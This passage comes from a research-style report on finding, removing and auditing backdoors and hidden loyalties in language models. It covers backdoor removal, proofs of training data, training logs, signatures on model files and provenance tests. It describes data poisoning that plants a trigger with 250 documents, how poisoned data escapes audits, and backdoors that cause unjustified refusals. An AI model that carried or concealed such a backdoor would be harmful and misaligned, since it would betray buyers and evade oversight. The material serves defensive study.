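This experiment tested removal, so it doesn't contradict the 2024 result on detection. A direction is useful for detection if dangerous prompts score differently on it from safe ones, but it is useful for steering only if the model's later layers use it to produce the bad answer.

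*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they encounter a trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, it found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

Steering is more promising when the defender has information about the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) treats a backdoor as a single direction and edits it out of the weights, layer by layer. This direction overlaps with the one that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and deleting all of it would make the model less safe, so the method keeps the part shared with refusal. Across six attacks on two model families, it reduced attack success rates more than the methods it was compared with and did less damage to the model.

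Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss harm that steering does to a model's written answers, so a model repaired this way may have become worse at its job even if it still scores well.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. Other researchers have replied in print that a defence may neutralise a backdoor without finding it. NIST could have done this with the random number generator Dual_EC by replacing the point Q, one of its constants, with a point whose origin could be checked. It would not have needed to learn whether the NSA had the secret number that made the original Q exploitable.

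*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) is an early example for language models. Since the defender can't find the trigger, the method disturbs the model's activations to push it towards harmful answers, and trains it to answer well anyway. The defender needs only a rough idea of the bad behaviour. The method removed backdoors much more successfully than the same training without the disturbance, which achieved little or nothing.

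*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), an article published in November 2026 on a Russian security news site, describes three newer methods. It claims that two of them cut the share of successful attacks from almost 100% to between 0 and 10% in some tests. These two methods remove backdoors from small sets of added weights or isolate them during training. The third is for defenders who don't know the trigger and have no clean copy of the model, and the article gives no success rate for it.

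The third method comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, March 2026). Li and Kim first looked at where a backdoor is stored. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. They took a poisoned version of Meta's Llama 2 and undid some of the changes the poisoning had made to its weights. Undoing the changes to attention left the backdoor working, while undoing all the changes to the MLPs removed it.

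The backdoor was also stored redundantly. Removing it required undoing the MLP changes in at least twelve consecutive blocks, and shuffling the changes between blocks didn't disable it. A defender therefore can't expect to find one faulty part and cut it out.

Li and Kim make several copies of the suspect model and train each to respond to a different made-up trigger with a different bad behaviour. For every copy, they train a partner on the same clean data without the trigger, and subtract one set of weights from the other:

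Δ = weights with the new backdoor − weights of the clean partner

The made-up backdoors should differ in detail from copy to copy, so the parts of the model that change in every copy are probably the ones it uses to link triggers to behaviours in general. Li and Kim remove or reset those parts in the suspect model, then train it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its fluency. According to their paper, the method consistently removed backdoors that changed the tone of answers, caused unjustified refusals or inserted malicious code.

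In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor of their own in a model and then trained the model to ignore it, which also weakened the unknown backdoor already there. They compared how different triggers shift a model's activations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, the similarity in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and still 0.6 to 0.8 between an inserted word and a writing style. Some of this similarity may arise because the models write similar answers.

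*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found across six models that training away one backdoor can weaken several others. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that planting known backdoors and then retraining the model reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%. Together, these results make it more plausible that different backdoors share some mechanisms.

It is less clear that a hidden loyalty would use the same mechanism. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as comply with harmful requests. A buyer who suspects a loyalty may not know whom it serves or how the model would favour them. The closest case in Li and Kim's tests is a model that changes its tone about something when it encounters a trigger. A loyalty that affects many kinds of answer without a particular trigger might survive the treatment, because there would be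 no single link between trigger and behaviour to break.

A repair may also hide a backdoor instead of removing it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to leave the knowledge in place and block access to it, sometimes through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. Researchers who plant a backdoor can test a repair by trying the trigger again, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't. Even this test may miss a behaviour that has only gone dormant.

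Cleaning every model this way would avoid false alarms, though it would take some computing and might reduce the models' quality. It would also erase evidence of tampering. A ministry that successfully cleaned a supplier's model would have a safer model but still not know whether the supplier had tampered with it or whether to buy the next one.

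## Checking how a model was made

A ministry that wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model could ask for the model's training records. Someone would then have to verify that the supplier used the data it declared and that those data contain nothing suspicious. Researchers have made progress on the first task with small models, but few suppliers keep or publish the necessary records.

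### What the supplier hands over

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a check on how a model was trained a "proof of training data". They assume that the supplier may lie but trusts the verifier, perhaps a regulator, to keep its secrets. The supplier gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small model, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

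The verifier could repeat the whole training run and compare the final weights, but this would take as much computation as the original. An honest supplier would also fail this check, because small differences in how hardware does arithmetic mean that no two runs end with exactly the same weights. Choi and colleagues therefore check every segment of the training with a test that needs little computation, and repeat only a few segments.

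### What the verifier recomputes

A dishonest supplier could work backwards from a finished model by inventing an innocent dataset and choosing starting weights close to the final ones. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the supplier to derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character in the dataset changes both, so the supplier can't swap in another dataset later and keep the rest of the transcript. Deriving Dual EC's constant Q from the hash of a text would have protected it in much the same way.

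The next test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just trained on. It predicts those texts slightly better than similar texts it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The measure is

memorisation = average error on unseen texts − error on this text

Suppose the average error on unseen texts falls from 3.30 to 3.25 between two checkpoints, while the error on one training text falls from 3.20 to 2.90. The gap between the two errors, which measures memorisation of that text, rises from 0.10 to 0.35. This suggests that the model trained on the text in that segment of training. The verifier samples 1% of the texts in each segment. If the supplier has lied about the order of the training data, only about half of the sampled texts should show a larger rise than the typical training text. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of seeing at least that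 many under a false order is about 0.2%.

The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, since an unusually large move may mean undeclared training. Finally, it reruns the suspicious training segments and a few random ones, and compares the resulting weights with the reported checkpoints, allowing for hardware noise.

Choi and colleagues put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the original training. The verifier calculates errors for four samples, each 1% of the data, and calculating an error costs about a third as much as training on the same text:

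4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

Retraining is extra. Repeating just one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add about 5.6%.

### Which false claims the tests caught

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of lie.

| What the supplier did | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joined two training runs, hiding the data behind the second | The weights jumped at the join, and memorisation of earlier data stopped abruptly |
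| Invented checkpoints to smooth over such a jump | The model showed no sign of having just trained on the claimed data |
| Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's declared data | Too many texts showed little memorisation |
| Added undeclared data to a segment: 50% more of the same kind, or 5% of program code | The weights moved too far, and retraining gave a different result |

Undeclared data matter most for detecting a hidden loyalty and are the hardest to catch. The memorisation test can't detect them because the verifier doesn't have the texts. Retraining can detect them only if the verifier picks an affected segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition of data to a few segments and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

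Proof of training data also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses the model's own attempts at tasks, because those attempts don't exist when training begins. It is therefore better at catching a supplier that misreports a large part of its data than one that hides a small part.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

Poisoning a small part of the training data may be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 were enough for the backdoor to work in models of every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

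The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, that would have been less than the data for one of the 18,000 training steps.

A supplier could even declare the documents and rely on nobody reading them. The transcript would be true, so it would pass every test. If all the training documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the largest models' data would contain

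260 billion / 1,680 ≈ 155 million documents

and about one in 620,000 would be poisoned. An inspector who read 100,000 random documents would have a 15% chance of seeing even one. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to read nearly 1.9 million, which would take about 15 years of full-time work at a minute each.

A program could read them all, but with the false alarm rate of the monitor in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, it would wrongly flag about three million.

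A program could easily find the documents Souly and colleagues used, because each contained the same trigger followed by gibberish. Documents that teach a loyalty could look like ordinary commercial or political writing. However, teaching a loyalty probably takes more than 250 documents, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

### Records made during training

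Newer methods collect evidence while the model trains. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software designed mainly to make research results more trustworthy. It keeps a signed log of every training step, with a hash of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. Each entry depends on the previous one, so the supplier can't secretly rewrite an old one. The software also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the logged data produced the logged change.

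A single false step would escape this check 99% of the time. But if undeclared documents affected 250 steps, the chance that all of them escaped would be only

0.99^250 ≈ 8%

In tests, the method reliably detected added data, which Choi and colleagues' memorisation test misses. It slowed training by at most 19% on models with up to 2 billion weights. Its main weakness is that the logging program runs on the supplier's computers. The fast version assumes that the supplier can't alter or imitate the program, which is reasonable for a research leaderboard but much less reasonable for a supplier with help from an intelligence agency.

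A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust. It lets a supplier prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier. Their scheme does not prove the training steps, only how the finished model performs. The supplier first commits to a set of weights in a way that hides them but prevents later changes. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

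This would stop the supplier of a closed model from adapting it to the auditor's questions. The auditor would still learn only how the model handles those questions, so a loyalty with a rare trigger could go undetected.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that there was no technical way to check a leading developer's claims about its training. They estimate that a working prototype for large models is about three years away and would add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

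*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes how a buyer who pays others to train a model can check for tampering. The buyer splits the training into parts, has several cloud providers repeat some of them, and compares the results. A provider that tampers with a repeated part will return different weights from the others. This method doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

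### What suppliers publish today

A few developers publish nearly everything about how they made their models. The American institute Ai2 (2025) released the 5.9 trillion tokens on which it trained its Olmo 3 models, and Willison (2025) notes that Ai2 also publishes its training process and checkpoints. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre did much the same with Apertus, releasing its training code and intermediate checkpoints, according to AIhub's *Apertus* (2025).

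With these materials, outsiders can search the data and run some of Choi and colleagues' tests. The researchers did this with Pythia, an older family of models whose developers published the exact order of the data. But the full protocol works only if the developer derived the starting weights and the data order from the dataset before training began.

Most models described as open source come with weights but no training data, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. The European Union's AI Act only requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A buyer can learn from a summary that a developer used news sites or public code, but can't use it to find 250 documents among millions, and can't check that it is complete.

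### What a signature on the weights proves

Some suppliers sign their model files by hashing each file and using a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can hash their own copy and check it against the signature. If the check passes, the copy is identical to the file the supplier signed (*Sentry*, 2025).

A supplier can sign a rigged model as easily as a clean one, so a signature doesn't show that the supplier is honest. Juniper's altered firewall software was likewise a genuine Juniper release. Signatures do protect against tampering on the way to the buyer, but only if the buyer checks them. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but checking the signatures after download is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). A signature would also make it hard for a supplier to deny having issued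 a file in which someone later found a hidden loyalty.

Many people run a compressed copy of a model rather than the file the developer signed. Compression stores each weight less precisely, often with about 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually does the compression and could alter the model at the same time. If the third party signs the result, the signature shows who compressed the model but not whether they made other changes.

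A buyer could check whether a compressed model was made from a given original by compressing that original and comparing the two files, much as HCSEC did when it tested Huawei's software for binary equivalence. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models and found that none recorded all the information needed for this. All of them omitted the compiler's settings, which affect how a computer rounds numbers. By contrast, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can be rebuilt exactly.

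Using only the published information, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common compressed format from four collections. After they worked out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly, so the problem looks fixable. However, a match would show only that the model was compressed faithfully, and any loyalty in the original would probably remain in the compressed version.

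### How buyers learn which base model a product uses

Buyers don't always know whose model they are running. In March 2026 Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed the connection when they pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor said only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model.

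In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Both companies therefore knew about the arrangement, but a customer with a policy against Chinese models could have broken that policy unknowingly. Cursor later described its method in a paper. It used the same method for Composer 2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

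Someone who has the weights can test a model's ancestry directly. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical, whereas adapting an existing model usually changes its weights only slightly. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two lists of weights, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching weights, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared weights. Identical lists score 1, and long unrelated lists score about 0. For example, a parent model with weights (2, −1, 3) and an adapted version with (2.1, −0.9, 2.9) score 0.999.

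*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face do not document a parent model. The paper's tool reads a small sample of each model's weights and combines cosine similarity with three other measures. In a test, it found the correct parent for all 13 adapted models and made no false match in 107 other comparisons. A compressed copy of the French model Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses a different measure. Three models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 on it, and seven independent models of the same design scored below 0.00005.

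Comparing weights doesn't always settle whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and the analysis disappeared from the internet before any neutral party had repeated it.

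A weight test also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model's weights are unrelated to the original's, but it may still pick up some of the original's habits, as the experiment on fondness for the United Kingdom showed.

Buyers of closed products have to rely on the model's answers to check how it was made. For *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour, in four languages. Models are poor at producing random answers, and each has its own pattern. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 tended to answer 47. The whole survey cost $34.44.

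The most striking result was for Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers differed from those of an open Qwen model by 0.141. Two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by 0.140, and answers from different models by 0.463. Bruckner stresses that such findings are statistical, are not accusations, and can have innocent explanations. The result is a good reason to ask Writer what its model is based on, but it does not prove that the model is based on Qwen.

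Tests that compare models' answers are less reliable than tests that compare their weights. Bruckner's method assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. It placed an NVIDIA model closer to Qwen than to Llama, although NVIDIA openly derived the model from Llama. This was probably because heavy later training had changed how the model answers. When the threshold is set so that false matches and missed matches are equally common, both rates are 7.3%, so comparing one product with 164 unrelated models would produce about 12 false matches. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by testing whether a product resembles its suspected parent more closely than unrelated control models do.

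A buyer who knows the base model can identify which supplier's conduct matters and which public tests apply. The buyer can't tell from this alone whether the base model has a hidden loyalty, or whether the company that adapted it added one.

### When the supplier refuses access

A buyer who has only the weights can check a signature, compare the model with known models to see whether they are related, and test the model's behaviour. The buyer can't establish what data the supplier used, whether a published dataset is complete, or whether the supplier trained the model further on other data. A customer of a closed service usually can't confirm that other customers get the same model, or that today's model is the one an auditor tested last month.

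A developer's refusal to disclose how it made a model is poor evidence of a hidden loyalty, because most developers refuse. They have ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding copyright claims. A dishonest supplier can therefore refuse without standing out.

A supplier that wants to protect its secrets could let a verifier repeat parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this could check practically every property of a training run, but only if the supplier provides the full transcript. A Chinese developer and an American regulator, for example, would first have to agree on which data centre to use.

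Large buyers could make a verifiable training record a condition of purchase, which would give honest suppliers a reason to keep one. Buyers would have to ask before training starts, because a supplier can't go back and derive the starting weights from a hash or log training steps it has already run.
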